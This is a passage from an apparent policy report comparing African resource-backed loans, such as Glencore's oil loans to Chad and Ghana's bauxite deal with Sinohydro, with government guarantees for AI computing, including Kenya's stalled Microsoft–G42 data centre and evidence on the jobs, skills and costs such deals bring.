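Within a year of each announcement, the public will probably be able to read the government-to-government text for about half of the first 20 AI access deals that governments announce in 2027, since memorandums are easy to publish and close to half of the minerals agreements have been published. It will be able to read both the price of the computing and the electricity tariff for no more than three of the 20. Most of the prices that become public will emerge through court cases, audits, company filings or payment disputes, as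 they did with the loans, rather than from the governments that signed.

The second prediction would be wrong if four or more deals had both figures public, and the third would be wrong if the signing governments themselves published most of the prices. Host countries will probably also keep buying access to American frontier models without having read the framework. This last prediction would be wrong if the United States published the rules for foreign customers, or if providers began reproducing them in their contracts.

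## How a deal becomes a debt problem

A country that repays a fixed sum each year from its oil income bears the whole loss when the oil price falls. Suppose it exports 10 million barrels and owes $150 million in loan payments each year.

| Oil price per barrel | Export income | Loan payment | Payment as a share of exports | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | $1,000 million | $150 million | 15% | $850 million |
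| $75 | $750 million | $150 million | 20% | $600 million |
| $50 | $500 million | $150 million | 30% | $350 million |

When the oil price halves, the money left over falls by 59%. If the country needs $600 million a year for imports and its other debts, a $250 million surplus becomes a $250 million shortfall. Savings may cover the shortfall for a year or two. After that, the government has to cut imports, stop paying somebody or borrow again, and any new lender will know that the oil price has fallen.

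Repaying a fixed dollar amount in oil also takes more barrels when the price falls. A payment of $150 million takes 1.5 million barrels at $100 a barrel and 3 million at $50. If the loan instead fixes the number of barrels per period, a lower price makes repayment take longer but doesn't increase each delivery, as long as the lender keeps to the agreed number. Mihalyi and colleagues report in the NRGI study that when oil prices began to fall in 2014, China Development Bank (CDB) asked Ghana for 15,000 barrels a day instead of the agreed 13,000. They think the request may have contributed to Ghana's decision not to draw the second half of the loan.

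### What became of the borrowers

Oil fell from over $100 a barrel in mid-2014 to under $30 in early 2016. By 2019, ten of the 14 countries in the NRGI study were in serious debt trouble. For poorer countries, this meant the IMF considered them in debt distress or at high risk of it. For countries that borrow on the markets, it meant a credit rating of "highly speculative" or worse.

The table leaves out Guinea, whose first loan dates from 2017. The shares of GDP are rough because they count everything lenders promised, including money they never paid out and money the borrower had already repaid.

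| Country | Loans agreed 2004–2016, as a share of 2016 GDP | Serious debt trouble? | Part the loans played |
|---|---|---|---|
| Republic of Congo | 65% | Yes | Major |
| South Sudan | 42% | Yes | Major, alongside civil war |
| Angola | 25% | Yes | Major |
| Chad | 21% | Yes | Major |
| Ecuador | 14% | Yes | Contributed |
| Niger | 13% | No | None apparent |
| Venezuela | 12% | Yes | Major, in a badly mismanaged economy |
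| DRC | 10% | No | A more distant risk |
| São Tomé and Príncipe | 8% | Yes | Little; it was not repaying the loan |
| Ghana | 8% | Yes | Minor |
| Sudan | 3% | Yes | Little; it had owed arrears for decades |
| Zimbabwe | 2% | Yes | Little; it had owed arrears since about 2000 |
| Brazil | 1% | No | None apparent |

Six of the eight countries with loans worth at least a tenth of GDP got into debt trouble, as did four of the five with smaller loans. Thirteen countries are too few for a proper comparison, but these numbers count against the simple explanation that the loans caused the trouble.

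The four countries with small loans had other problems. Sudan and Zimbabwe were behind on their foreign debts long before 2014. São Tomé repaid none of the $30 million it owed Nigeria because the oil project meant to fund repayment never produced any oil. Ghana issued $3 billion of bonds between 2013 and 2015, twice what it drew from CDB, and its payments to CDB had not yet begun. The study's count of ten troubled borrowers is correct, but the number of countries that these loans harmed is closer to five or six.

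The loans were large relative to public finances in South Sudan and Angola. South Sudan spent over 95% of its oil revenue in 2017–18 on repaying advances. Angola's oil-backed loans reached $25 billion in 2016, more than half of the government's debt. Two years later, Angola asked the IMF for a bailout and promised not to take new oil-backed loans.

Resource-backed loans made up only about 8% of borrowing in sub-Saharan Africa between 2004 and 2018, according to a World Bank paper by Mihalyi and colleagues. They can still do a lot of damage because governments tended either to avoid them altogether or to borrow heavily through them. In the typical country that took them, they amounted to more than 30% of the government's foreign debt. The IMF treated renegotiating these loans as a key step towards manageable debts in Angola, Chad and the Republic of Congo.

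### Oil traders in Chad and the Republic of Congo

In 2013 and 2014 Chad's state oil company took out about $2 billion in oil-backed loans from lenders led by Glencore, with a government guarantee. It spent $1.36 billion of this on Chevron's quarter share in the Doba oilfields. When the oil price collapsed in 2014, both the value of that share and the income meant to repay the loans fell.

The contract let Glencore take all of the state's profit oil from the project and up to half of its royalty oil, a limit that rose to 70% in 2016. In 2015 Glencore bought the oil at up to $12.50 a barrel below the Brent benchmark, though some of that discount probably reflected the low quality of Chad's heavy crude. Repayments that year took about half of the government's receipts from the project after costs. In 2016 they took 90%, which left little of the money the government had relied on for salaries.

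Chad then made the loan harder to collect. The state company sent some of the pledged oil to a domestic refinery instead of to Glencore, and the president threatened to give Glencore's trading rights to ExxonMobil. In 2018 Glencore agreed to lower the interest rate from LIBOR (then the benchmark rate for lending between banks) plus about seven percentage points to LIBOR plus two. It also extended the loan from eight years to sixteen. Debt payments fell from 67% of the relevant oil revenue in 2017 to 31% in 2018, according to IMF calculations that Mihalyi and colleagues cite.

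The World Bank team, however, found that clauses linking payments to the oil price had cancelled almost all of the benefit to Chad. By September 2020 Chad was asking Glencore to suspend payments. It reached a further agreement with its creditors, including Glencore, in November 2022, after higher oil prices had made the debt easier to service.

The Republic of Congo's state oil company borrowed from Gunvor, Trafigura and Glencore, but the finance ministry did not have the loans on its books. The IMF learned of them only in June 2017, when the company was struggling to repay them. Public debt rose from 70% of GDP to about 120% after the oil price fell. Some of that rise would have happened anyway, because GDP shrinks when oil is cheap, but the hidden loans added to it.

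Congo first tried to borrow more. When Glencore and Trafigura offered in December 2016 to wait until 2019 for their oil, the government would agree only if they advanced another $380 million, and they refused. In April 2019, China gave Congo fifteen more years to repay, without reducing the principal. The IMF had required that agreement before it would lend. According to Mihalyi and colleagues, the two traders still had no settlement when the World Bank paper came out in 2022.

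A state-backed AI company could surprise its government in the same way. If it signed a ten-year lease for computing capacity and the customers it expected didn't come, the finance ministry might first learn of the lease when the company asked for a bailout.

### Whether the loans caused the trouble

Chad's accounts leave little doubt that the Glencore loan drained its budget, but they don't prove that Chad would have stayed solvent without it. A government determined to spend $2 billion in 2014 might have sold bonds instead, and would have owed interest on them during the same slump in oil prices.

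Mihalyi and colleagues do not claim to have proved that the loans caused the distress, and their study has no comparison group that would let them test this.

The effect of a pledge is easier to see once a crisis has begun. In 2018 Venezuela stopped paying some of its bondholders while its state oil company kept paying oil-backed loans from China and Russia. Giving some lenders priority in this way makes a default harder to settle, whatever caused it.

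On the other hand, a government with one large creditor has to persuade only that creditor, while a bond may have thousands of holders, and a few can refuse a settlement that the rest accept. Lenders such as Glencore also have drilling or trading interests in the country and want to keep doing business there. China let Venezuela pay only interest for two years on $19 billion of loans, and Angola renegotiated its payments in 2015. Such relief is often temporary, and Venezuela's difficulties returned when the two years ended.

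High interest rates explain little of the damage from Chinese loans. China Eximbank charged fixed rates of 0.25% to 2% on some African loans when African governments were paying 5% to 11% on bonds. South Korea lent to the DRC at 0.01%.

These are favourable examples. A more systematic comparison by a World Bank team found that resource-backed loans carried somewhat higher interest on average than unsecured loans, though most fell within the range that covered 90% of the unsecured loans they were matched with. Glencore's loans to Chad were clearly more expensive than comparable ones.

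So most of these governments borrowed very large sums at ordinary interest rates. Halving the interest would have helped them much less than borrowing half as much. A host country negotiating an AI deal could make the same mistake by winning a discount on each hour of computing and then committing to buy far more hours than it needs.

### Is Ghana's bauxite deal a debt?

When Ghana agreed its deal with Sinohydro in 2018, ministers argued that it was barter and would add nothing to the national debt, because Ghana would exchange refined bauxite for roads. The parliamentary opposition called it a loan and took the question to the IMF. The classification mattered because Ghana was in an IMF programme and had little room to borrow.

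The ministers had a point, since Ghana was to repay from a new industry without diverting existing taxes, but the terms are those of a loan. Ghana pays interest at 2.8 percentage points above LIBOR, a management fee of 0.7%, a commitment fee of 0.5% a year and a one-off insurance premium of 7%. In the World Bank paper, Mihalyi and colleagues quote a clause that requires the government to "use other sources" to repay Sinohydro if bauxite receipts fall short. This clause makes the deal a loan in economic terms, because Ghana bears the loss if the bauxite industry fails. In true barter, Sinohydro would have borne at least part of that loss.

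São Tomé's agreement with Nigeria put the risk on Nigeria, the lender. Repayment was to come from the oil project's revenue, so São Tomé did not pay when there was no oil. Nigeria disputes the outcome, but the comparison with Ghana is still useful because both borrowers could say that a resource would repay the loan, and only Ghana had promised to pay if it didn't.

Classification also affects whether a deal appears in debt statistics. Of the 30 African loans it studied, the World Bank team could find only half in the Bank's own debt database. One likely reason, according to a later presentation by Mihalyi, is that borrowers did not always classify an advance against future exports as debt.

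It is harder to tell whether a guarantee to buy computing counts as debt than whether a resource-for-infrastructure deal does. The IMF normally counts something as debt when a borrower has received value under a contract that obliges it to pay later. By that test, Ghana owes Sinohydro for each road the company has built. A government that promises to buy computing from a data centre has received nothing when it signs, so the promise may not appear in its debt figures.

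A government's guarantee to pay for AI computing capacity is a contingent liability, a sum it owes only if some event occurs, in this case too few customers. Payments from ministries and businesses cover the bill if they use the capacity. Otherwise the treasury pays for idle machines, and any bill it fails to pay becomes an ordinary debt. The provider can also borrow against the guarantee to fund construction, in which case the host country is supporting a loan that doesn't appear on its own books.

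### The guarantee Kenya did not give

President William Ruto announced a data centre during a state visit to Washington in May 2024. Microsoft and G42, the company leading the UAE's AI campus, would invest $1 billion in the centre at Olkaria, about 100 kilometres north-west of Nairobi. It would run on geothermal power and provide Microsoft's cloud services to governments and businesses in East Africa. *A $1 billion Microsoft data center is stalling* (Tolomia, 2026) reports that the first phase would need about 100 megawatts and that the companies eventually hoped to reach 1 gigawatt.

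The companies were bringing the money, which made this look safer than a Chinese loan, but they also asked the government to guarantee payment for a certain amount of capacity every year. The talks broke down after the government could not offer as much as Microsoft wanted, according to unnamed people quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft's African Data Center Falters on Payment Demands* (2026). The size of the guarantee is not public.

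Kenya's National Treasury seems to have been the obstacle. In 2025 the technology ministry wrote a concept note for the project and asked the Treasury for funding, but the Treasury did not approve it, according to anonymous officials cited in Semafor's *Energy shortfall 'problem' scuppers Kenya's $1B Microsoft data center* (2026). By that August, both sides knew that the centre would miss its opening date of May 2026. The officials did not say whether the funding was for the purchase guarantee, but the two accounts are consistent. If it was, the Treasury had a chance to refuse the guarantee, while Congo's finance ministry never had a similar chance.

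Kenya had good reason to be careful. Its port authority had already guaranteed freight for the Mombasa–Nairobi railway, and the railway company was still far behind on its debts. The Next Web's *Microsoft-G42 Kenya data centre stalls over government offtake demands* adds that the local market was too small to justify a $1 billion centre and that financiers increasingly want guaranteed revenue in riskier countries. The article cites no source for these claims, but they plausibly explain why Microsoft asked for guaranteed revenue.

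If Microsoft would not build without a guarantee, that would also be a reason for Kenya to refuse to give one. Microsoft sells cloud computing worldwide and can forecast demand better than a finance ministry can, so its reluctance may have meant it doubted that enough customers would come. It may equally have been confident of demand and wanted cheaper finance. Kenya could have tested this by offering to guarantee a small share of the capacity and seeing whether Microsoft would take the risk on the rest.

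Ruto gave a different explanation at a meeting in Nairobi around the end of April 2026. He said the data centre would need a third of Kenya's installed capacity of about 3,000 megawatts. Semafor reported that he warned running it would mean blacking out half the country. He used the example to argue for raising capacity to 10,000 megawatts by 2030, part of a $38 billion infrastructure programme.

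His figure fits the full 1-gigawatt campus. The first phase would have used about 3% of installed capacity, which is a lot for one customer on a tight grid but would not have blacked out half the country. The power shortage is therefore a good reason to doubt the long-term plan, but the dispute over payments is a better explanation for why the first 100 megawatts stalled.

John Tanui, principal secretary at the information ministry, said the project "is not failed or withdrawn" in an interview quoted in NDTV's *Microsoft's $1 Billion Kenya Data Centre Project Halts Over Payment*. He said the two sides were still discussing the centre's scale, structure and power supply. Philip Thigo, Kenya's technology envoy, said Ruto had been describing an energy problem and had not called the project off. Talks were also continuing on a separate 60-megawatt centre with a local developer, EcoCloud.

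Nothing since then suggests a breakthrough. In August, Africa Confidential's *Data centre boom hits power shortages* (2026) described the project as suspended. In September, Microsoft appointed Angela Nganga, a specialist in government relations, to lead its East African business. She took over the project, which *Microsoft Names Angela Nganga East Africa Lead* (Whitehead, 2026) called the company's most stalled in Africa. The appointment might mean that Microsoft wants to reopen the talks, but it had to fill the post anyway.

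In October Microsoft said that it would close part of its Nairobi engineering hub, opened in 2019, but that it remained committed to Kenya, allAfrica reported. Engineers at the hub write software, so the closure is weak evidence about the data centre.

Amaco, a Greek energy group, has proposed a $1.5 billion AI data centre in Mombasa that would not use the national grid (Whitehead, 2026, *Greek Firm Proposes $1.5bn Off-Grid AI Data Centre in Mombasa*). Going off-grid would address Ruto's objection, but it leaves open who will buy the computing.

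Olkaria is not under construction, but Airtel is building a much smaller centre outside Nairobi for $150 million. Semafor gives its size as 44 megawatts. Airtel has moved the completion date from early 2027 to July 2027, according to Telecompaper's *Airtel Kenya pushes Nxtra data centre launch in Tatu City*.

If Microsoft and G42 return to Olkaria, they will probably build 100 megawatts or less, with a guarantee covering only part of it. If they revive the project at its original scale without a guarantee, that would suggest the demand for a guarantee was mostly a bargaining position.

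### Paying for power that nobody used

Governments have given this kind of guarantee for electricity for decades. An investor builds a power station, and the state utility promises to pay for its capacity whether or not anyone needs the power. The promise is reasonable during a shortage, because the investor has only one possible customer and blackouts are very costly.

Ghana signed many such contracts during the power cuts of 2012 to 2016. Demand then grew more slowly than supply. In July 2019 the finance minister, Ken Ofori-Atta, told parliament that Ghana had 5,083 megawatts of installed capacity and a peak demand of about 2,700. About 2,300 megawatts were on take-or-pay terms, so the country was paying more than $500 million a year for power it did not need. Private generators later threatened to shut down over unpaid bills.

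Officials signed each contract in a crisis, and none was obviously foolish, but together the contracts produced a surplus. A government short of computing could easily overbuy in the same way, particularly if its health, education and interior ministries each sign with a different provider.

In Pakistan, a cheaper substitute made the surplus worse. Households and factories bought Chinese solar panels and took less power from the grid, but the utilities still owed the power stations fixed payments. Recovering that cost from fewer units of electricity raised the tariff, which gave customers another reason to buy panels. In October 2024 the government ended five of the contracts early. A ministry with a long guarantee for a closed model could face a similar problem if its departments found that a free open-weight model met their needs.

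Computing capacity is easier to resell than electricity because customers abroad can use it over the internet. A host country with spare capacity might therefore recover some of its money, if the contract allows resale and the security conditions on the chips permit the customer.

But power stations stay useful for much longer than chips. Ghana's peak demand has grown by more than a thousand megawatts since 2019, so plants that stood idle then are useful now. A government that bought too many chips in 2019 could not have waited for demand to catch up, because hardly anyone would want those chips today.

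### What a ten-year compute guarantee could cost

Suppose a government guarantees $100 million a year for ten years, or $1 billion in total, in return for a fixed amount of computing. The table shows the market value of that computing, added up over the ten years without discounting. All the figures are assumptions chosen to show how the risk works.

| Change in the market price each year | Value if the host uses everything | Value if it uses 40% |
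|---|---|---|
| Falls 20% | $446 million | $179 million |
| No change | $1,000 million | $400 million |
| Rises 5% | $1,258 million | $503 million |

If prices fall 20% a year, the government would pay $100 million in the tenth year for capacity that a new customer could rent for $13 million. If prices rise, the deal would be a good one if the government used all the capacity, and it would break even at about 80% use. Low use is the more consistent risk, because at 40% use the government loses money in every row of the table.

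Recent changes suggest that prices could either rise or fall. Amazon cut its standard price for renting servers with Nvidia's H100 chip by 44% in June 2025. In January 2026 it raised the price of reserving servers with the newer H200 by about 15%. These are one company's list prices, and large customers negotiate their own, but the changes still show how quickly a shortage can interrupt a fall in prices.

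The longer-term trend in computing prices is downward. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing performance a dollar buys had been improving by about 30% a year. That is equivalent to the price of the same performance falling 23% a year, which is close to the table's first row.

Prices for using models have fallen much faster. In March 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given level of performance was falling by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the task. A ten-year guarantee to buy answers from today's model at today's price would be almost worthless to the host after two or three years.

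The companies that own the most chips don't expect them to last ten years in commercial use either. A server's accounting life is its owner's estimate of how long it will be worth running. In January 2025, Amazon shortened that estimate for some of its servers from six years to five, citing the pace of AI development, while Meta lengthened its own to five and a half. Under either estimate, a provider would have to replace the chips at least once during a ten-year guarantee. If the contract doesn't require the provider to do so, the host may spend the second half of the guarantee paying the original price for machines that other customers have abandoned.

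A government might instead promise to spend $100 million a year on computing at the market price, so that it would never overpay. But if prices fell 20% a year, the same money would buy more than seven times as much computing in the tenth year as in the first, and the government would have to find a use for it.

A resource exporter would owe the guarantee on top of everything it already owes. The country in the opening example, which sells 10 million barrels and repays $150 million each year, could add a $100 million compute guarantee and still have $750 million left with oil at $100 a barrel. At $50, the two payments would take half of its export income and leave $250 million. Its ministries would be cutting their budgets at the same time, so they would probably use less of the computing, and the treasury would have to pay for the unused part when it could least afford to.

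## What the host country gains in infrastructure, jobs and skills

A country can repay a loan on time and still gain little from what it bought. Contractors finished Ethiopia's electric railway to Djibouti in 2016, but trains did not start running until 2018 because the power lines were late.

A railway or data centre may bring the host country four separate gains: the infrastructure itself; jobs; skills and orders for local firms; and a state better able to run and regulate its infrastructure. Governments tend to announce all four at once. Most careful studies measure the effects of Chinese finance in general, including aid and ordinary loans. The evidence on loans repaid from resources comes mainly from case studies.

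### Works delivered

Chinese lenders have financed a lot of construction in Africa. Foster, Islam and colleagues (2026) credit Chinese finance with about 9 gigawatts of hydropower since 2000, or 24% of sub-Saharan Africa's total, in *China's infrastructure finance in Africa*, a study for the think tank ODI Global. Elsewhere they describe the 9 gigawatts as commitments, so some of it may be unfinished. They also count 5,600 kilometres of new or upgraded railway, almost 9% of the region's network.

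Guinea is the best example of these gains. The Kaleta dam opened in 2015 and raised the country's electricity generation by 40% that year. Industrial customers reported 214 hours of power cuts a month in 2006 and 14 in 2016. Two surveys ten years apart can't show how much of that fall came from the dam, but few other changes could raise a country's generation so much in one year. A larger dam, Souapiti, followed in 2021, but the transmission lines to the capital were late, so much of the new power couldn't reach customers.

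In Angola, a Chinese loan paid to rebuild the 1,344-kilometre Benguela railway, which was supposed to carry copper ore to the coast. The rebuilt line did not meet the technical standard for heavy ore traffic. Copper and manganese make up less than 20% of what it carries, and a state subsidy provides half of its revenue.

In *Empowering Africa*, Wang and Xu (2025) used satellite images of light at night to estimate how likely settlements were to have electricity in 850 regions of 54 African countries from 2012 to 2020. They compared each region's yearly change with the capacity of any Chinese-financed power plants there, of which there were 26 across the continent. Each additional 1,000 megawatts raised the likelihood of electrification in the plant's region by 0.4 percentage points, with a margin of error from almost zero to 0.8.

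This effect is small. The average region went from 34% to 37% over the period, and judging by the study's averages, the Chinese plants account for only one or two per cent of that improvement. The true share is probably larger, because the grid carries power to other regions and the model counts only gains in the region where the plant stands. Power stations without Chinese finance had no detectable effect. Wang and Xu suggest this is because many of those stations were old, and because many Chinese projects also paid for the lines that take power to customers.

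The broadest comparison of resource-backed deals is AFREWATCH's *China's Resources-for-Infrastructure (R4I) Model* (2026), which covers Cameroon, the DRC, Guinea, Zambia and Zimbabwe. AFREWATCH, an advocacy group, relied on documents and on reports by partner organisations in each country. It judged the overall result negative in Cameroon, low to negative in the DRC, and mixed in the other three.

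Some of these cases are only loosely resource-backed. Cameroon financed a 15-megawatt dam with an ordinary concessional loan, Zambia did not always pledge its copper, and Zimbabwe's $5 billion platinum deal collapsed before anyone built anything. The DRC and Guinea are clearer cases. In the DRC, a 2021 assessment cited by AFREWATCH found that the partners had met 11 of their 17 mining obligations but had fully met none of the six on infrastructure. Contractors had also built stretches of road that did not connect into useful routes. The assessment predates the 2024 renegotiation and the faster work that followed.

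Guinea borrowed €329 million for a highway into the interior and €186 million for streets in its capital, secured by income from Chinese-run bauxite mines. AFREWATCH credits the highway with shorter journeys and easier trade, though it reports poor construction and bad drainage. The highway and the capital's streets were the only projects carried out from the first phase of four under the $20 billion agreement of 2017.

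Ghana's Bui dam, which China Eximbank financed with loans backed by cocoa income, added about 400 megawatts of generating capacity in 2013. A drought that year kept it from increasing the electricity supply straight away.

### Jobs near the projects

Construction creates jobs for about two years. Guo and Jiang (2021), in *Chinese Aid and Local Employment in Africa*, matched the locations of 360 Chinese infrastructure aid projects with household surveys of 559,724 people in ten countries. They compared people near active projects with people near sites where work had not yet begun, and both groups with people who had no project nearby. People near an active project were two percentage points more likely to have work in the first year and three points more likely in the second. After that, the difference was too small to distinguish from zero.

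Schools, hospitals, water systems and power facilities had longer-lasting effects. People with little education gained only during construction, while better-educated people did better after it ended.

Aid funded all 360 projects, on easier terms than most resource-backed loans. But a road needs much the same workforce however the government pays for it, so the pattern probably holds for those loans too. AFREWATCH also found only short-term jobs in Guinea, along with complaints of low pay and unsafe conditions, though it had no comparison group.

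Chinese companies in Africa employ mostly Africans, despite the common complaint that they bring their own workers. In the four surveys that Guo and Jiang cite, Africans made up between 74% and 89% of the workforce. The lowest figure comes from companies in Angola and Ethiopia, where the share was not far below that of other firms. Angola borrowed heavily against oil, but the survey does not separate oil-backed projects from the rest.

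Whether the wider local economy grows is less clear. *The World Bank and China* (Chai and Tang, 2024) found that Chinese infrastructure projects lastingly increased night-time light nearby, a common proxy for economic activity, but found no significant effect for World Bank projects. *Chinese aid and local corruption* (Isaksson and Kotsadam, 2018) instead found more light around World Bank projects and no short-term change around Chinese ones.

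The two studies measured different things. Isaksson and Kotsadam included all kinds of aid with a physical site, and health projects were the largest group. A clinic can save lives without making a town brighter at night, so Chai and Tang's result is the better guide to the effects of roads and power stations.

More light in one place may also mean less activity in another. Bluhm and Dreher found that Chinese-financed transport projects moved activity from city centres to their outskirts, without evening out differences between regions. A new road might make a suburb richer partly by drawing activity away from the old centre.

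### Skills and local suppliers

In a McKinsey survey of 1,073 Chinese firms in eight African countries, which Guo and Jiang also cite, 64% provided training and 43% offered apprenticeships. These figures don't measure what anyone learned. The survey also included factories, whose owners expect to stay and so have more reason to train staff than a contractor who will leave when the road is finished.

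Foster and colleagues describe infrastructure projects that trained people because the deal provided for it. Ethiopia's power company negotiated training for local engineers and academics when it built the Adama wind farms with Chinese partners. The contractors on the Djibouti railway agreed to send Ethiopian staff to technical universities in China. Ethiopia needed the training because it had never had a national workforce for an electric railway, but nobody has reported how many of those staff now hold senior jobs on the line.

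Local suppliers have done less well. China's export credits require the borrower to use Chinese contractors and equipment, so African firms get subcontracts at best. AFREWATCH blames this requirement, along with imported labour and materials, for the weak effect on local business in Cameroon, the DRC and Zambia. The requirement explains only part of the problem. A country with no turbine manufacturer would have had to import turbines whoever lent the money, though it could have hired local firms for more of the earthworks, transport and catering.

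### Running and regulating what was built

A subsidiary of the Chinese contractor was supposed to run Kenya's Mombasa–Nairobi railway until 2024 for about $1 million a month. Kenya fell behind on the fees and the contract ended in 2021, so the national railway company had to take over whether or not it was ready. In Cameroon, the small dam in the AFREWATCH study opened 18 months late, reached only 75–80% of its capacity and still depended on the Chinese contractor for maintenance.

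Regulators often acted too late to affect a project. In Ethiopia, officials assessed the environmental impact of the Gibe III dam well after construction had started. In Guinea, builders ran the bauxite-backed highway through protected forest before the responsible authority had approved the environmental study. Chinese lenders usually avoided interfering in how a government supervised its projects. This saved time and made them popular with ministers, but it left weak regulators without outside support.

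There is also evidence that Chinese aid projects increase local corruption. Isaksson and Kotsadam matched 227 Chinese aid sites with interviews of 98,449 people in 29 African countries. People near an active site reported more experience of corruption than people near a site where a Chinese project would start later. Comparing active sites with future ones allows for the possibility that Chinese projects go to places that were already more corrupt. They found no consistent pattern of this kind around World Bank projects.

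The study found no increase in economic activity that would explain the result, so its proposed explanation is that Chinese projects change local norms about bribery. That explanation is less certain than the result. The study also looked at petty corruption around aid projects, so it can't be used to judge whether a minister took a bribe over an oil-backed loan.

### What data centres have added so far

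Hung, Adan and colleagues (2026), in *Financing Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure*, examined 46 publicly announced African AI infrastructure projects from 2019 to 2025, worth $12.7 billion in total. Capital and physical infrastructure accounted for 73% of the funding, while control stayed with the few global technology firms that dominate compute. The projects are concentrated in South Africa, Kenya, Nigeria and Egypt.

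Announced projects do not always get built. Microsoft and G42's data centre in Kenya, which would make up 8% of a total that size, has stalled. *The Environmental Cost of Digital Sovereignty* estimates that Africa has roughly 15,000 AI chips. The United States authorised more than twice that number for G42 alone in November 2025.

Foreign control is common outside Africa too. About 70% of national AI projects in an index cited by *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) have a foreign partner, and four-fifths of those partners are American. According to the index, a country that builds its own data centre to escape American cloud companies mostly ends up depending on another American product, such as chips. For example, Cassava Technologies, an African-owned company founded by a Zimbabwean entrepreneur, plans to spend $700 million on AI data centres in five African countries, but it is buying the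 chips from Nvidia.

Few people work in a data centre once it is open. The best-known figures come from *Data Centers in Virginia* (2024), a report by the audit commission of the legislature in the state with the world's largest cluster of data centres. It found that a typical site employs up to 1,500 workers at the peak of construction, which takes 12 to 18 months, and about 50 full-time staff afterwards, half of them contractors. Guo and Jiang found a similar but less steep rise and fall in jobs around Chinese projects. In an African host country, fewer of the construction jobs will probably go to local people, at least on its first big site, because much of the electrical and cooling work needs specialists.

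The effect on electricity could be much larger than the effect on jobs. In Ireland, data centres' share of metered electricity use rose from 5% in 2015 to 22% in 2024, according to the national statistics office. Virginia's audit commission estimated that growing demand, mainly from data centres, could add $14 to $37 to a typical household's monthly electricity bill by 2040. Both places have strong grids and almost universal access. Where many people have no electricity, a new data centre might compete with them for power, or it might pay for power stations that also supply them.

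Which of these is more likely depends on the price the data centre pays for power. Foster and colleagues found that Zambia's state utility agreed to buy power from a Chinese-financed dam for 13 to 16 cents per kilowatt-hour, when customers were paying 5 or 6 cents. A 100-megawatt data centre running all year would use 876 million kilowatt-hours. If the data centre paid the ordinary customer price, the utility would lose $61 million to $96 million a year supplying it. If the data centre paid the full cost, it would help to repay the loan for the dam.

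When Guinea's dams had more power than the grid could carry, a data centre near Souapiti could have used some of the surplus without taking electricity from anyone. But droughts have cut output at dams in Guinea, Ghana and Zambia, so the data centre's operator would have to agree to shut down part of the site in a dry year.

### A data centre compared with a mine

A data centre that mostly serves customers abroad is like a mine in that most of its output leaves the country. The host exports electricity in the form of computing.

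The table compares the likely gains from both with those from subsidised use of AI models. The entries are based on the evidence above where there is any, and otherwise on how each business works.

| Gain | Mine | Data centre for foreign customers | Model access with training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works | The mine, and sometimes a road or railway | A building, a grid connection and perhaps a power station | None |
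| Jobs | Construction, then steady work while the ore lasts | Construction, then a few dozen posts | Few new posts; existing staff may get more done |
| Skills and suppliers | Mechanics, electricians, hauliers | Electrical, cooling and network technicians | Spread across everyone who learns to use it |
| State's ability | Inspecting and taxing mines | Regulating power and data | Buying, testing and supervising AI systems |

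A data centre probably builds less local capability than a mine does. It teaches skills that banks, hospitals and phone companies also need, which is an advantage over learning to process ore, but it employs very few technicians. A large mine employs many more people for decades and constantly needs repairs and transport.

The best argument for the data centre is that the host country could use its output. Ore needs a smelter and then a factory before it is useful, while a local hospital could start using the same chips as a foreign bank within days. African companies and researchers have mostly depended on cloud services in Europe or the United States, which adds delay and cost, according to *Mapping the Artificial Intelligence Divide in Africa* (2026). A nearby data centre could reduce both. Delay matters for payments and video, but hardly at all for someone waiting several seconds for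 a model to write an answer.

Having chips nearby is not enough to attract local users. Tsado and Miller, who both run organisations promoting African AI, warn on the World Economic Forum's website that new data centres may sit empty without affordable chips, suitable data, customers and reliable power. They have an interest in making this argument because they want more investment in all of these, but Kenya's port authority and Ghana's power stations had the same problem when customers did not come.

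### Paying for use instead of a building

A government could spend its money on access to existing models and on teaching people to use them. The argument for this is that AI helps the people who use it, wherever the machines are. A nurse in any clinic with electricity and an internet connection can use a model hosted abroad, but she gains nothing from a data centre outside the capital that serves foreign banks.

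The nearest precedent among Chinese-financed projects is the expansion of Ethiopia's telephone network by the Chinese company ZTE under a $1.9 billion agreement. Mobile subscribers rose from under 1.2 million in 2007 to about 17.5 million in 2012, though mobile phones spread quickly almost everywhere in those years, so not all of this growth was due to the project. Ethiopia benefited much more from millions of people being able to make calls than from the jobs at ZTE. A study of fast internet in Africa that Guo and Jiang cite found that the employment effects came mainly from skilled jobs and educated workers, which suggests that these workers gain first.

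*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) studied 39,849 patient visits at 15 clinics in Nairobi run by Penda Health. Clinicians with an AI assistant that checked their decisions made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than clinicians without it. The clinics had coached their staff to use the assistant. OpenAI, which supplied the model, took part in the study, and patients did not report significantly better recoveries. Still, the study measured an improvement in primary care, an ordinary public need, that did not require Kenya to build a data centre.

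*From Chalkboards to Chatbots*, a World Bank study by De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues (2025), evaluates a six-week after-school programme in Nigeria in which secondary-school students used a chatbot with a teacher's guidance. These students scored about 0.3 standard deviations higher on a final test than students who had not been offered a place, which is a large gain for six weeks. But the other students got no extra lessons, so some of the benefit may have come from spending more time with a teacher.

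Suppose access and training cost $200 a year for each public employee. The $100 million annual compute guarantee in the earlier example would then cover 500,000 employees. If employing each of them costs the government $4,000 a year, they would have to become 5% more productive for the scheme to break even. If only a third of them used the model regularly, those users would have to become 15% more productive. The main figure to track is therefore how much the access is used, as it is for a data centre.

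For most host countries, access and training look like a better first purchase than a large data centre. They cost less to try, and a government can stop after a year if nobody uses them. But this approach has serious weaknesses. The money goes to a foreign company every year, and the host is left with no equipment if it stops paying. It also does little for people without electricity, who would gain more from a power line. *Financing the AI Triad* (Velasco and Adan, 2026) proposes that poorer countries finance compute, data and algorithms together, and a country with good engineers and its own languages to serve may well need some compute of its own.

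A proper test would randomly assign clinics or government offices to three groups. One would get access to a model, another access and training, and the last the same money to spend on whatever its managers thought most useful. Researchers would measure errors, waiting times or completed cases, since log-ins would show only that people had tried the model. They should also switch some of the trained staff to a cheaper open-weight model after a year. If those staff kept most of their improvement, the country would have gained a skill that did not depend on one supplier.

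## How access already paid for can be withdrawn

When China Eximbank stopped lending for the Congolese public works programme in 2012, it could not take back the roads that contractors had already finished. But an AI provider has to supply access to its model every day, so a ministry that has paid for a year can lose the service in an afternoon, as every customer of two American models did on 12 June 2026.

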